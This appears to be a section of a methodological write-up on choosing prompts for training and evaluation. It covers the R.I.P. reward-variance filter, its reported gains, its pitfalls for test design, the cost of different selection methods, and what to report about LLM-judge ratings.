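Pass rates need a way to mark answers right or wrong, which many open-ended requests lack. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P.*, propose a filter for training prompts that needs only a score for each response. It assumes that a poor prompt tends to produce some poor responses, and that their quality varies more because the model has to guess what the user meant. The filter works in three steps:

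1. The model that will be trained answers each prompt 64 times.
2. A reward model, trained to predict how good a response is, scores the answers.
3. The filter keeps prompts whose worst answer has a high enough score and is long enough, and whose best and worst answers are not too far apart.

Training Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on filtered WildChat prompts instead of unfiltered ones raised its Arena-Hard score by 8.7 points and its WildBench score by 9.9. Yu and colleagues also had the much larger Llama 3.1-405B-Instruct rate each prompt five times without seeing a response. Like some other alternatives they tried, this brought only marginal gains, so in this case the responses were a better guide to which prompts were useful for training.

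Two of the rules could do harm if they were used to choose test questions. The length rule could remove "Who was the president of the US in 1975", because a good answer is just a name. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which reuses the filter, requires the worse response to be at least 1,878 long, presumably in characters. The rule about gaps could remove hard but clear requests that a model sometimes gets right, which are the ones that the pass-rate filter in *Act Wisely* keeps.

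For open-ended tasks, *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) adapts the method by scoring an instruction by its lowest-rated response and dropping the other two measures. Djuhera and colleagues, studying preference data, found that ratings of prompts and reward scores for responses were strongly correlated, but that filtering on either one alone was not enough. A builder could use both, for example by having a person read requests that the judge rates as clear but whose responses vary widely.

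### Cost and the choice of models

Measuring instructions costs far more than rating them. For 10,000 instructions, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Model outputs | Also needs | Result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating each | 10,000 short ratings | Nothing | The judge and the rating prompt |
| Eight attempts by one model | 80,000 answers | A way to mark answers | That model |
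| R.I.P. | 640,000 answers | A reward model | The model answering and the reward model |
| Item response theory, 12 models, 32 attempts | 3,840,000 answers | A way to mark answers | The group of models |

Models need to generate fewer answers if the builder first uses the ratings to shortlist instructions from the log. Having 12 models attempt 1,000 shortlisted instructions eight times each takes 96,000 answers. This shortlist leaves out any good instructions the judge rejected, so the builder should also have the models attempt a sample of the rejects.

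The choice of models can also make the test unfair. Suppose models A and B each fail 30% of the requests in a log, but not the same requests. If the builder keeps only the requests that A failed, A will score badly on the test while B may do well, even though the two are equally able. The builder should therefore avoid selecting questions with models that the test will compare, or should give all of those models the same influence on the selection.

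### What to report about the ratings

Readers need enough detail to judge the ratings and repeat them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends some of the following for judges of responses, and the same information is useful for instructions:

- The exact judge model, the date, the settings and the full rating prompt.
- Whether the judge saw the instruction alone or also a response or answer key.
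- The number of ratings per instruction, how much they varied and how the builder combined them.
- The number of parse failures and what happened to those instructions.
- The size of the hand-labelled sample, how the builder chose it, who labelled it and how well they agreed.
- The judge's sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off, with confidence intervals and the sources of uncertainty they cover.
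- Whether the ratings are raw or corrected, and the method of correction.
- For measured difficulty, the models, the number of attempts and how the builder marked the answers.
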